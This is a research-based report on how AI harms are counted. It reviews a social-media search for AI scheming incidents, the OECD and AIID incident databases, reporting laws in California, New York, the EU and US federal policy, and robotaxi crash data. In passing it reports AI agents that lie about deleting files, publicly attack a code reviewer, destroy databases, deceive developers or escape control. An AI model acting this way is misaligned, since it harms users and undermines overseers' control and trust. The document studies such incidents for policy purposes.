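One response to these gaps is to search outside the news. *Scheming in the wild* reports a search for scheming, which it defines as an AI system covertly pursuing goals that conflict with what its users or developers want. The researchers, from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, suspected that journalists would overlook most cases. For example, a coding assistant that deletes a file and lies about it rarely injures anyone, and explaining the incident can take several paragraphs of technical detail.

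People do complain about such things on social media, often with a screenshot. The researchers searched X (formerly Twitter) for posts that mentioned AI, contained a word related to scheming or an expression of surprise or fear, and included an image or a link to a shared chat. The search covered posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026.

| Stage | Number remaining |
|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search | 3,391,950 |
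| Posts that passed a first language model | 183,420 |
| Posts that scored at least 5 out of 9 | 895 |
| Separate incidents after merging duplicates | 698 |

The researchers told the first model to keep anything borderline. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then read each post's text and images and scored it, and was told to choose the lower score when in doubt. To merge duplicates, the researchers grouped posts with similar wording, then looked for posts about the same product and kind of action within 60 days of each other. They checked 14 widely shared incidents by hand.

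Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, the lowest qualifying score, which allows for partial evidence, minor behaviour or some doubts about credibility. The highest score was 8, for an AI agent that published a blog post attacking a volunteer who had rejected its code contribution to matplotlib, a popular software library.

AIID also has an entry for the matplotlib case and appears to include two other incidents that the study describes, in which one coding agent destroyed a live database and another erased a user's entire drive. So databases that rely mostly on the news pick up some technical incidents, at least the spectacular ones. The search of X probably adds more among the hundreds of smaller cases, which are also the hardest to verify.

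To check the scoring, two human experts and nine language models each rated 52 posts. The researchers measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.70 between the two experts and 0.77 between Claude Opus 4.6 and the experts' combined score. That is a good result, but the researchers picked this model because it did best on these same posts, so it might do a little worse on new ones.

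Because real incidents are rare, even a low error rate can also produce many false alarms here. Only about one in 200 posts that reached the second model scored 5 or more. If the model gave a passing score to one irrelevant post in 400, about 460 of the 895 that passed would be false alarms. A sample of 52 posts is far too small to detect an error that rare. Checking a few hundred of the 895 by hand would give a much better estimate of how many are genuine.

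Some of the posts could also be fake, since anyone can edit a screenshot, though not a conversation behind a shared chat link. The researchers told the model to give lower scores to jokes, advertisements and implausible claims, and looked into the background of some cases, but they accept that some false reports may have got through.

They argue that this kind of monitoring could detect incidents within minutes, far faster than AIM. The study did not compare the date of any post with the date of a formal report, so it provides no estimate of lead time.

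### More incidents, but not a larger share of the news

The number of scheming incidents rose by a factor of 4.9, from 65 in the first month of the search to 319 in the last. Over the same period, the number of posts that passed the first model rose by a factor of 1.7, and the number that mentioned AI with a negative reaction rose by a factor of 1.3. General interest in the subject therefore doesn't seem to explain the increase. But the researchers note that people may have been using AI agents much more by March, or may have learned to post clearer evidence. To separate these possibilities from a real change in how AI systems behave, they would need a measure of exposure, such as how many hours people ran these agents.

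In the summary of a conference talk, the OECD (2026) reported that the number of incidents in AIM was rising but that their share of all AI-related events in the news was stable. By September 2026, the OECD stated on AIM's page that the share had gone down.

If the amount of AI news roughly follows the amount of AI use, a stable share means that each use of AI is about as likely to cause harm as before, and that incidents are increasing because people use AI more. A falling share would mean that AI was becoming safer to use.

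But AI news also grows for reasons that have little to do with use, such as share offerings, new laws and arguments about data centres. If the number of AI news events doubles from 1,000 to 2,000 a day while incidents rise from 10 to 15, the share of events that are incidents falls from 1% to 0.75%. If use of AI has grown by only 20% in that time, incidents per use have risen by 25%, even though the share has fallen.

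Journalists' habits could produce the same result. A minor collision involving a robotaxi might have been national news when such cars were new, but few reporters would cover it once the cars were common. The share of incidents would then fall even if the cars crashed as often as before. The share could also rise for a while after a famous accident, when editors are looking for similar stories.

Dividing by the total amount of AI news corrects for overall growth in AI coverage. If newspapers hire more technology reporters, who write more of every kind of AI story, the number of reported incidents will rise but their share will stay the same. The OECD's result is therefore some evidence that the press has not become more preoccupied with AI harms. It is much weaker evidence about the harms themselves, especially because AIM's figures include hazards, so a week of speeches about the dangers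 of AI can raise the total.

The same difficulty affects comparisons between kinds of harm. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts AIM's entries into 14 themes, including child safety, privacy and cyberattacks, and finds that some themes' share of the coverage is growing while others' is shrinking. Because the shares must add up to 100%, a surge in stories about deepfakes could reduce privacy's share even if the number of privacy stories were also rising.

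## Why AI incidents have no official case count

AIM's totals can't show whether AI is becoming safer, and no official body keeps a separate count of AI harms to compare them with. There is no official count partly because nobody has set up the reporting it would need. But some AI harms would be hard to count even if every company and hospital cooperated.

The CDC's count of meningococcal infections illustrates what a count depends on. The CDC has a case definition, and a laboratory test can confirm each case. Each infection affects one person, so the unit to count is obvious. Finding the bacteria in a patient's blood also shows what made the patient ill. Clinics and laboratories must report what they find, the population of the ten states is known, and the disease changes little from year to year.

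A chatbot's role in a user's self-harm is one of the best-known AI harms, but it meets few of these conditions. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* describes news stories since 2024 about the suicides of people, often teenagers, who had confided in chatbots. Lawsuits allege that the chatbots lacked adequate safeguards.

### Defining a case and choosing a unit

The framework's developers suggest a fairly precise definition. They count the conversations each year in which a US user seeks support with suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the AI system encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them.

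Someone with the transcripts could count cases using this definition, but the count would be less precise because no laboratory test could settle the difficult ones. Suppose a user mentions wanting to die halfway through a long conversation about work, and the chatbot gives a helpline number and then returns to the subject of work. One reviewer might decide that it failed to discourage the user, and another might disagree. Reviewers can still reach reasonable agreement on judgements like this, as the two experts who scored posts about scheming did. The framework's researchers also had a language model match database entries with their definitions. Its decisions differed from human reviewers' decisions about as much as the reviewers' differed from one another, though the comparison was too small to establish much.

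Choosing a unit to count is harder. If a chatbot encourages a man's thoughts of self-harm on six of the forty evenings he talks to it, and he then injures himself once, counting conversations would give six cases and counting injured people would give one. If newspapers cover the injury in May and a lawsuit in November, AIM might list two incidents.

In the existing databases, counting entries gives a very different result from counting instances of harm. Two AIID entries from 2024 matched the framework's definition, each about one person's suicide. Twelve entries from 2025 matched, and the researchers estimated that these represented between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm. Almost all of those instances came from two entries, one about OpenAI's statement on how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking and the other about an assessment of harmful chatbot characters on several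 platforms. From 2024 to 2025, the number of entries rose sixfold, while the estimated number of instances rose at least five-thousandfold.

AIM's matching entries rose from 8 to 77 over the same period. After the researchers removed duplicates and entries about general trends, one case from 2024 and three from 2025 remained.

The same difficulty arises with other harms. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live US government website in May and August, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). An official count could record this as one incident or as twenty. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists this question among the field's unsolved problems, because nobody has agreed how many incidents to count when the same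 failure recurs or one model harms many people.

An official body could set a rule for counting cases, such as counting each injured person once. Any such rule would be somewhat arbitrary, but keeping the same rule matters more for comparing one year with the next than choosing the best one.

### Deciding whether the chatbot was responsible

The man in the example might have been depressed for years and lost his job that month. A transcript can show that the chatbot encouraged him to hurt himself, but nobody can observe what he would have done without the chatbot.

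Researchers may be able to estimate the effect on a large group without knowing what caused any particular case, as epidemiologists do with smoking and lung cancer. Suppose that a million people who use a chatbot for emotional support have 1,300 serious self-injuries in a year, while a million similar people who don't use one have 1,200. The difference suggests about 100 extra injuries, although nobody could identify which of the 1,300 they were. Even with two million people, chance alone would mean that the true number of extra injuries could plausibly be anywhere from almost none to about 200.

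The groups might also not be similar, because people in distress may be more likely to confide in a chatbot. And the difference is a net figure, so a chatbot that contributed to 150 injuries and prevented 50 would produce the same result as one that contributed to 100 and prevented none.

A count can avoid the problem by recording every self-injury that followed a conversation about self-harm, whatever the cause. Drug regulators similarly collect reports of suspected side effects without first proving that the drug was responsible, and companies that run self-driving cars have to report crashes even when the software was not at fault. The resulting number could be official, consistent and independent of the news, though it would not be a count of harms that AI caused.

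### Who knows about the harm, and how many people use the system

A laboratory that identifies meningococcal bacteria has most of the information a report needs. In the chatbot example, the information is split between two organisations. The company has the conversation but usually doesn't know what happened to the user afterwards, and the hospital that treats the injury may never hear about the conversation. Sidhu and colleagues describe a broader version of this problem, in which the signs of an incident are scattered among cloud providers, developers and application makers, none of whom can see them all.

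A separate California law on companion chatbots, Senate Bill 243, will supply some of the data that companies hold. The version the governor signed in October 2025 requires operators to report each year, starting in July 2027, how often they referred users to crisis services. This official number will count the chatbots' responses to distress, not injuries. A company that got better at detecting suicidal users would report more referrals even if no more of its users were suicidal.

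Companies also know how many people use their chatbots, and OpenAI has published an estimate of the share of its users who discuss suicidal plans. But the framework's researchers found that for most AI harms, figures on use either don't exist or aren't public. For chatbots, these figures are missing mainly because most companies haven't published them.

Fraud is harder to assess. Almost anyone with a telephone could receive a call from a cloned voice, but the relevant population is the people whom fraudsters called, and fraudsters do not publish records of their failed attempts. The researchers could assess the trend in voice-cloning fraud only by using a much wider population as the denominator, which they consider weak. They could not classify the trend at all for cyberattacks and deepfake scams. Surveys about attempted fraud could fill some of this gap, but only for attempts that people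 noticed.

### Keeping the category stable

When influenza viruses mutate, laboratories can identify the new strain and still record it as influenza. "Chatbot" is a much looser category that can include general assistants, companions with invented personalities, voice assistants and the AI built into a search engine. The systems also change within a year. ChatGPT's users had GPT-4o at the start of 2025, GPT-5 from August and an updated GPT-5 from October. A total for 2025 combines all three, although OpenAI's own tests found that they differed in how well they responded to conversations about self-harm.

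Sidhu and colleagues point out that a technology-based classification written before the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots, would now put most incidents under "other". Revising the categories would solve this but make new figures hard to compare with old ones. A definition based on what happens to people should last longer. In ten years, doctors will still be able to recognise a self-injury that followed a conversation with a machine, even if nobody calls the machine a chatbot.

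Of the gaps in this example, only the cause of an individual injury seems impossible to establish in principle. Officials could choose a definition, a unit and a set of categories and keep to them. The reports and the number of users are missing because nobody collects or publishes them.

### How incidents can double while the risk falls

Without a count or a denominator, a total drawn from the news combines three quantities: how much people use AI, how often a use causes harm, and how much of the harm anyone reports. In symbols,

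recorded incidents = U × h × r

where U is the number of uses, h is the harm per use and r is the share of harms that someone reports. The table gives an invented example for chatbots. A database recorded 20 incidents in the first year and 40 in the second, and each of the last three rows is a possible explanation of the increase.

| | Conversations about self-harm | Harms per million conversations | Total harms | Share reported | Recorded incidents |
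|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 10 million | 20 | 200 | 10% | 20 |
| Year 2, safer chatbots | 20 million | 16 | 320 | 12.5% | 40 |
| Year 2, more dangerous chatbots | 10 million | 40 | 400 | 10% | 40 |
| Year 2, more attentive reporters | 10 million | 20 | 200 | 20% | 40 |

If chatbots become safer and the risk per conversation falls by a fifth, but the number of conversations doubles and the share of harms that reporters notice rises by a quarter, recorded incidents still double (2 × 0.8 × 1.25 = 2). The counts of 20 and 40 alone can't show whether this happened, the risk doubled, or only journalists' behaviour changed.

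Knowing the number of conversations would help, but it wouldn't be enough to tell how the risk changed. In the case where chatbots became safer, the database has two incidents per million conversations in both years, so the rate doesn't show the fall in risk. In the other two cases, the rate rises from two to four per million, even though the risk doubled in one and stayed the same in the other.

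The framework's researchers give a partial answer, which is that r cancels out when one year's count is divided by another's, if reporters miss the same share of harms every year. That is a good reason to compare trends instead of absolute numbers. But r probably does change for chatbots, since a widely covered lawsuit may make other families more willing to talk to reporters. The researchers' estimates for 2024 and 2025, in which harmful conversations increased by a factor of 1.7 and relevant conversations by a factor of 3, avoid this problem because they are based on OpenAI's published figures and data on how many people use chatbots, not on the number of news reports.

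### Disease counts are incomplete too

A sceptic could reply that disease counts have many of the same faults. FluNet leaves out everyone who had influenza but never took a test. A country that buys more test kits will find more cases even if no more people are ill, so its count depends on both how much disease there is and how much the country tests for it. Some official cases are wrong, like Georgia's outbreak of bluetongue. If researchers accept these figures as a reference standard, it may seem unfair to reject AIM's totals for being incomplete.

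A reference standard doesn't have to be complete. Suppose a group of clinics tests every patient who has a fever, but detects only one in fifty infections. If infections double, confirmed cases should roughly double too, regardless of news coverage. A researcher can then check whether news coverage also doubled.

AIM's totals don't allow this check, because if journalists lost interest in a harm, the totals in both AIM and AIID would probably fall. A researcher who compared the two databases would then find that they agreed, and might conclude that the harm had become rarer.

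Official disease counts also depend partly on the news. WHO asks governments about outbreaks that its analysts have read about, and a frightening story can send healthy people to the doctor. But a fixed counting procedure often leaves evidence of such effects. Suppose a scare raises tests from 1,000 to 2,000 and positive results from 100 to 110. The share of positive tests falls from 10% to 5.5%, which suggests that most of the extra patients were worried but not infected. A news monitor has no equivalent figure, because journalists do not record how many possible harms they looked into and dropped.

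A fairly small count would therefore be enough to test a monitor of AI harms. For example, twenty hospitals could ask every patient treated for self-harm the same question about recent chatbot conversations. They would miss nearly all the country's cases and could not establish that a chatbot had caused any of the injuries. Publicity might also make some patients more willing to mention a chatbot. But the hospitals would ask the question the same way each week, regardless of how many articles had appeared.

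### What the reporting laws require

Several governments have begun to require reports of serious AI incidents, so official figures of some kind will soon exist.

| Rule | Who reports | What they report | Deadline | What becomes public | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | No publication required | In force |
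| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Companies that supply or use high-risk systems | Serious incidents | 2, 10 or 15 days | No publication required | Start may be delayed |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Yearly anonymised report, from 2027 | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Yearly reports, from 2028 | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
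| US federal process | AI developers | Breaches, hacks and other incidents | No fixed period | Nothing announced | Still being designed |

### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to companies that train a "frontier model", which means a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Four kinds of event qualify:

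- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has become real
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

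The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must be capable of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have helped with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.

One person's suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot would almost certainly not qualify under the law. The law does not define "loss of control", so a lawyer might argue that the developer had lost control of the model, but a chatbot that gives dangerous replies is not obviously out of control. Even hundreds of such deaths might be left out of the official total, because the definition of catastrophic risk requires the deaths to arise from a single incident.

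Few other AI harms seem likely to reach the threshold. According to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, California officials said that the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, did not meet it. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) concludes that no escape by an AI agent has clearly met it so far. California's first yearly report might therefore contain very few incidents or none, and a total of zero would be useless for testing a monitor.

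Each report to the state includes the date of the incident, a short description and the reason it qualifies. A researcher could use these details to match the incident to a news alert and calculate the lead time, but the law exempts the reports from California's public records rules. Instead, the Office of Emergency Services must send the governor and legislature a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated" information, starting in 2027. Researchers could not use a yearly total to tell whether any particular alert came early.

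It will also be hard to compare one year's total with another's. The California Legislature told the state's Department of Technology to recommend annual updates to the definition of a frontier model. If the threshold of 10²⁶ operations changes, so will the number of companies that have to report. California may also allow developers to follow an equivalent federal rule instead, even if that rule does not require them to report to the state. California's total could then fall even if incidents were just as common.

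The law contains two definitions of a critical safety incident. The definition for companies' reports covers access to a model's weights only if it results in death or injury, while the one in the section on whistleblowers also covers access that results in property damage. From 2027 the attorney general will publish a separate summary of whistleblowers' reports, and anyone comparing it with the Office of Emergency Services' figures will need to account for this difference.

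New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is similar but has a shorter deadline. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026 and that developers must disclose incidents within 72 hours. Sidhu and colleagues report that New York adopted California's definition of a critical safety incident. An earlier version had set a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will take reports from developers and the public. The required details, including the date, are the same as in California, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The office will publish yearly reports on AI safety from 2028, according to *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*.

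Illinois has passed a law that also takes effect at the start of 2027, with essentially the same definition and a 72-hour deadline. A company might have to report one incident to all three states. Anyone who added up the states' anonymised totals could count it three times, because the totals would lack the details needed to spot the duplicates.

Three laws would not help with models that none of them cover. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, criticise New York's reliance on computing power, which is a poor guide to the risks of AI agents. They also note that a company that releases a model for anyone to download may have no way to observe what goes wrong. When someone runs a downloaded model on a home computer, their conversations are not stored on the company's servers.

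### The European Union

The EU's definition of a serious incident comes much closer to ordinary harms. As Sidhu and colleagues quote it, the definition includes any incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a person's death or serious harm to their health. It also covers serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. A single suicide could qualify if someone concluded that the chatbot had indirectly led to it. The company would have to make that judgement about its own product, using only the part of the information it has.

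Article 55 already requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. It is still unclear exactly which incidents count as serious. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face attack, but Fischer and Presta doubt that it had to, because the attack did not kill or injure anyone. The Commission has stated that cybersecurity breaches can count, but only in non-binding guidance.

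Article 73 covers AI systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as software for choosing job applicants. The reporting deadline is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and fifteen days for most other incidents. Most of the Act's high-risk rules were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing many of them, so regular reports under Article 73 may not begin for some time.

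Article 73 reports go to national authorities, and Article 55 reports go to the AI Office. According to the framework's researchers, nobody has a mandate to combine or publish the reports. The EU could eventually hold the best official records of AI harm among these jurisdictions without producing a case count that outsiders could use.

The laws also leave much of the reporting to the companies whose products failed. A laboratory usually has little to lose by reporting an infection, but an AI company's report may be evidence against it. Hoefer notes that a candid account of what engineers knew and when would be as useful to someone suing the company as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each failure to report, which may seem small next to the cost of a major lawsuit. The share of harms reported to officials could therefore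 change with companies' legal worries, much as the share that reaches AIM can change with journalists' interests. Official figures would still depend less on the news than AIM's do, but researchers could not assume that the share of harms reported stayed constant.

### The federal process

No US federal law clearly requires companies to report escapes by AI agents, according to Fischer and Presta. In October 2026 the White House began working on a reporting system through a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. The task force's charter, adopted on 15 October, gives it until 12 February 2027 to decide how the government should handle AI (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*).

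The task force's leaders have warned companies that they will not tolerate late notification. But the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). One of its leaders, the defence official Emil Michael, is to build a system for companies to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards). On 3 December the task force and AI companies set deadlines for some goals of an earlier accord, including hiring outside safety auditors, but Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes the accord as nonbinding.

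Three federal agencies have already published voluntary guidance with something like a case definition. It defines a "control incident" as one where an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take, and those actions compromise measures its operator put in place to limit the task or keep people in charge. Hoefer explains that the event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. It does not count if the main cause was an outsider who manipulated the agent. The guidance also defines a near miss and sets up channels for reporting both control incidents and near misses.

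This definition would be easier to apply than California's, and it should capture many more events. A company can compare an agent's logged actions with its instructions, without having to establish that anyone was harmed. If the government published the date and a short description of each incident, researchers could compare them with alerts from AIM and AIID. This would test only how well the monitors detect misbehaving agents. A chatbot that encouraged a user's self-harm in an ordinary conversation would probably not appear on the list, because it would not have acted outside its assigned task.

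## Self-driving cars: news reports compared with mandatory crash reports

Self-driving cars are the one area of AI in which companies have had to report harmful events to the government for years, whether or not journalists covered them, so a news-based database can be compared with an official count. Abraham and colleagues compared AIID with California's official count in the same study that estimated AIID's reporting delays, and found almost no relationship between the two. The result is discouraging for measuring AI harms from the news, but several problems with the comparison could have produced a weak relationship by themselves.

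### What California counted

Until April 2026, the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Collisions* required companies testing autonomous vehicles on the state's public roads to report any collision that damaged property or injured or killed someone within ten days. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) lists the reports by company and date, and had received 915 of them by 9 January 2026. The regulations also required an annual report of the miles each test vehicle drove in autonomous mode each month, so California had both a case count and a measure of exposure.

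In some of these collisions, the software was not driving. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) examined 305 collision reports from December 2019 to November 2022. In 145 of them, the collision happened in San Francisco and the software was in control or had just been switched off. The other 160 happened elsewhere or with a person driving. Most of the 145 collisions were fairly minor, and about 16% involved a reported injury.

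### How closely AIID followed the official count

Abraham and colleagues compared monthly totals from January 2019 onwards. AIID recorded 0 to 4 self-driving incidents a month, while the DMV recorded 0 to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two series was 0.123, so either one accounts for only about 1.5% of the variation in the other. With so few months of data, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.3.

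The researchers then shifted one series forwards or backwards by up to six months, in case the news was late. The best match was 0.199, with AIID two months behind the DMV, which was also not statistically significant. They suggest that journalists may take a couple of months to report some collisions. But their AIID series appears to use the date of each incident, so an article in June about a crash in April would count towards April. The two-month lag may well be a coincidence, since it was the best of the 13 shifts they tried.

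They also used an algorithm to find the months when the average level of each series changed:

| Series | Months when the level changed |
|---|---|
| AIID incidents | February 2021, October 2022, November 2024 |
| California collisions | April 2020, February 2021, December 2021, August 2023, November 2024 |

Two of AIID's three change dates also appear in the other row, but this is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems. Every date in the table is a multiple of five months after January 2019, which suggests that the algorithm considered only every fifth month. With about 16 possible dates, random sets of three and five would share at least two dates about one time in five.

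### Agreement between phases

Abraham and colleagues' main aim was to sort kinds of AI incident into phases, as epidemiologists do with epidemics. Their six phases run from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated". A month with no incidents goes into the first phase. For other months, the phase depends on how high the count is compared with the rest of the series and whether it has been rising over three months. They applied these rules separately to AIID and the DMV crash reports and checked how often the phases matched.

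The two series were in the same phase in 13 of 85 months (15.3%). If they were unrelated, they would be expected to match by chance in about eight months (9.7%). This expected share is calculated by multiplying the share of AIID months in each phase by the share of DMV months in that phase, then adding the six products.

Cohen's kappa measures how far the observed agreement exceeds chance, as a fraction of the most it could exceed it:

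κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.056 / 0.903 = 0.062

A score of 0.062 means that knowing AIID's phase for a month barely helps in guessing the DMV's phase. By comparison, the two experts who scored posts about scheming reached 0.70 on a weighted version of the same measure.

But much of the disagreement was unavoidable. AIID had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, so all 46 fell into the "no evidenced occurrence" phase. No months in the DMV series did, because Abraham and colleagues report at least one collision every month. Even if the other 39 months had all matched, agreement would have been only 46% and kappa about 0.40. Among those 39 months, the phases matched in a third, compared with roughly a fifth expected by chance. This agreement is still weak, but a little better than across all 85 months, where kappa was 0.062.

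The DMV series should probably also have had a few empty months. The California DMV lists no collisions for April 2020, November 2020 or December 2023, and the study's range of monthly totals starts at zero.

### Cruise in 2023

The two records disagree most clearly about Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. On 2 October 2023 one of its driverless cars in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise stopped operating its cars later that month.

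According to Abraham and colleagues, Cruise's reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. The DMV's list has only about five a month for that summer, but it also shows Cruise's reports ending on 27 October. Self-driving incidents in AIID rose by 0.37 standard deviations between the six months before the suspension and the six months after it, which the researchers attribute to a surge in media coverage. Someone who had only AIID's figures might have thought the roads were becoming more dangerous, even though one of the two largest fleets had stopped driving on them.

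The increase was small, however, and far from statistically significant. A standard deviation in AIID's monthly counts is about 0.87 incidents, so 0.37 standard deviations is about a third of an incident a month, or two extra incidents in half a year. News reports and crashes can move in opposite directions this way, but two incidents are too few to establish that they did.

The DMV's list includes Cruise collisions on 27 September and 6 October but omits the 2 October crash that led to the shutdown. This is probably because the ten-day rule applied only to cars operating under a testing permit, and Cruise had a separate permit for commercial service. If researchers used the list as a reference standard, they would have to count AIID's entry for this crash as a false alarm.

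The gap may have affected other companies too. Waymo, Cruise's main competitor, has 35 collisions on the list for April to September 2023 but 16 for November to April, although it did not shut down. Some of its cars may have moved from testing into commercial service, where the rule did not apply. A bill in the California Legislature's 2023–2024 session would have required reports during both testing and commercial service.

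### What the mileage adds

Companies drove 23.4 million autonomous miles in California between December 2020 and November 2024, according to figures Abraham and colleagues collected. AIID recorded 39 self-driving incidents in that time, or 1.67 per million miles. The monthly number of incidents stayed roughly flat, but the number per million miles fell by an average of 0.023 a month, or about 1.1 over the four years.

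The paper concludes that growth in driving, rather than any increase in danger, explains the number of incidents. This is plausible, and nobody could have considered it without mileage data. But the decline in incidents per mile was not statistically significant (p = 0.274), and the calculation divides incidents from several states by miles driven only in California. Dividing by mileage also cannot correct for journalists losing interest in robotaxi crashes.

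The DMV lists about 490 collisions for those four years, or roughly 21 per million miles using the same mileage. AIID has 39 incidents, not all of which were California collisions, so it contains at most 8% of the official collisions.

The missing collisions also undermine a comparison with human drivers. Abraham and colleagues note that AIID's rate of 1.67 per million miles is similar to the national rate of about 2.1 police-reported crashes, though they advise caution because AIID includes near misses and software faults. AIID's omission of over 90% of the test cars' collisions is a larger problem. The official rate of 21 isn't comparable with the human rate either, because California counts minor scrapes that ordinary drivers would never report to the police.

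### Different events and very few of them

The low correlation is less worrying because AIID and the DMV were counting different things. AIID's 75 incidents come from across the United States. Some involve Teslas running software under human supervision, which Abraham and colleagues do not consider autonomous. Others are not crashes, including two of the three incidents that the researchers rated most serious: a navigation app that directed drivers towards a wildfire, and allegations that Tesla had misrepresented its driver-assistance features. The third was the Cruise dragging, which they list under January 2023 instead of October. If their monthly series has the same mistake, one of its most important crashes appears nine months too early.

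Small numbers would have kept the correlation low even with a perfect match in subject. Suppose that AIID contained only California collisions, and that every collision had the same small chance *p* of getting into it. If *m* is the average number of collisions a month and *V* is their variance, the expected correlation is

r = √( pV / (pV + (1 − p)m) )

In the DMV's list, *m* is about 9 and *V* about 22. AIID has around 0.8 incidents a month, so *p* is about 0.09, and the expected correlation is 0.44. Even if journalists picked collisions at random and their interest never changed, the correlation would be well below 1. If half of AIID's incidents had nothing to do with California's test cars, the expected correlation would drop to about 0.23, which is within the range that the data allow. The study's result is therefore equally compatible with news coverage that rises and falls with collisions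 but includes very few of them, and with no relationship at all.

Abraham and colleagues also describe January 2019 to February 2025 as 85 months, but it is 74. The month numbers in their analysis of Cruise confirm that the series began in January 2019, so 85 months would run until January 2026. Their AIID data ended in February 2025. They may have counted the last 11 months as zeros for AIID, even though the DMV was receiving about 12 reports a month by then. If so, removing those months would probably raise the correlation, perhaps to around 0.2, and would also remove 11 of the 46 months in which the phases could not match.

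A fairer test would use only crashes of autonomous test vehicles in California and end both series in the same month. It would still include few incidents, whereas the influenza study compared news with hundreds of outbreaks.

### The case for expert panels

Abraham and colleagues argue that software cannot identify phases from AIID's counts, but that experts who read the reports and know the industry could. Their demonstration uses only AIID.

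The researchers first remove Teslas and incidents outside California. They then assume that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, so the number of incidents depends mainly on how far the cars drive. An expert then only needs to work out when driving increased or decreased, which the reports offer clues about. The researchers pick three events: a collision between a Google car and a bus in February 2016, a Cruise crash with several injuries in June 2022, and a Cruise car dragging a pedestrian in October 2023. They interpret these, respectively, as the arrival of self-driving risk in California, Cruise's expansion and Cruise's departure. In their view, this reasoning identifies two of the most important changes in the official data.

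The argument is partly convincing. Reading the reports would prevent the most obvious mistake about Cruise, because any article about the dragging, unlike a monthly total, would mention that the company had taken its cars off the road.

The researchers did the reasoning themselves instead of convening a panel, and they already knew the history of Waymo and Cruise and had analysed the DMV data. Knowing what happened next makes it much easier to pick the three incidents that matter out of 75. They also removed the irrelevant incidents only for this exercise, so they worked with cleaner data than the software did.

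The researchers' dates don't closely match the official record. The nearest changes in the DMV series are in December 2021 and August 2023, respectively six and two months before the Cruise events they chose. The DMV had also received ten collision reports, the first in October 2014, before the bus crash they used to mark the arrival of risk. Cruise was reporting collisions by January 2016, more than six years before the crash they used to mark its expansion. They may have been thinking of its commercial service, but a panel relying only on AIID could have missed years of testing.

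To test the idea properly, researchers could give AIID's reports to people who don't know the industry's history and, before showing them any official data, ask them to write down when the risk changed. Researchers would also need to check Abraham and colleagues' assumption that cars do not become more dangerous, because a monitor is most useful when that assumption is wrong. If a software update made a fleet less safe, experts who expected incidents to rise with mileage might attribute the extra crashes to more driving.

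### Federal crash reports

The federal government has a larger set of crash data. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's (NHTSA) *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* has required named companies to report certain crashes nationwide, including those of cars in commercial service. The order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, and "Level 2" systems, which steer and control speed but need a driver to pay attention. A crash can qualify if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it.

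NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) currently gives companies five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends anyone to hospital, sets off an air bag or involves a pedestrian or cyclist. For automated driving systems, companies must also report a crash within five days if a vehicle needs towing, and report most crashes with over $1,000 of damage by the middle of the next month.

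No published study seems to have checked AIID or AIM against these reports. *AVOID* (2023) comes closest. Its dataset combines federal and California crash reports with news and social media from around the world. It was designed to collect as many incidents as possible, not to measure how many of the officially reported ones appeared in the news, but it could be a useful starting point for that.

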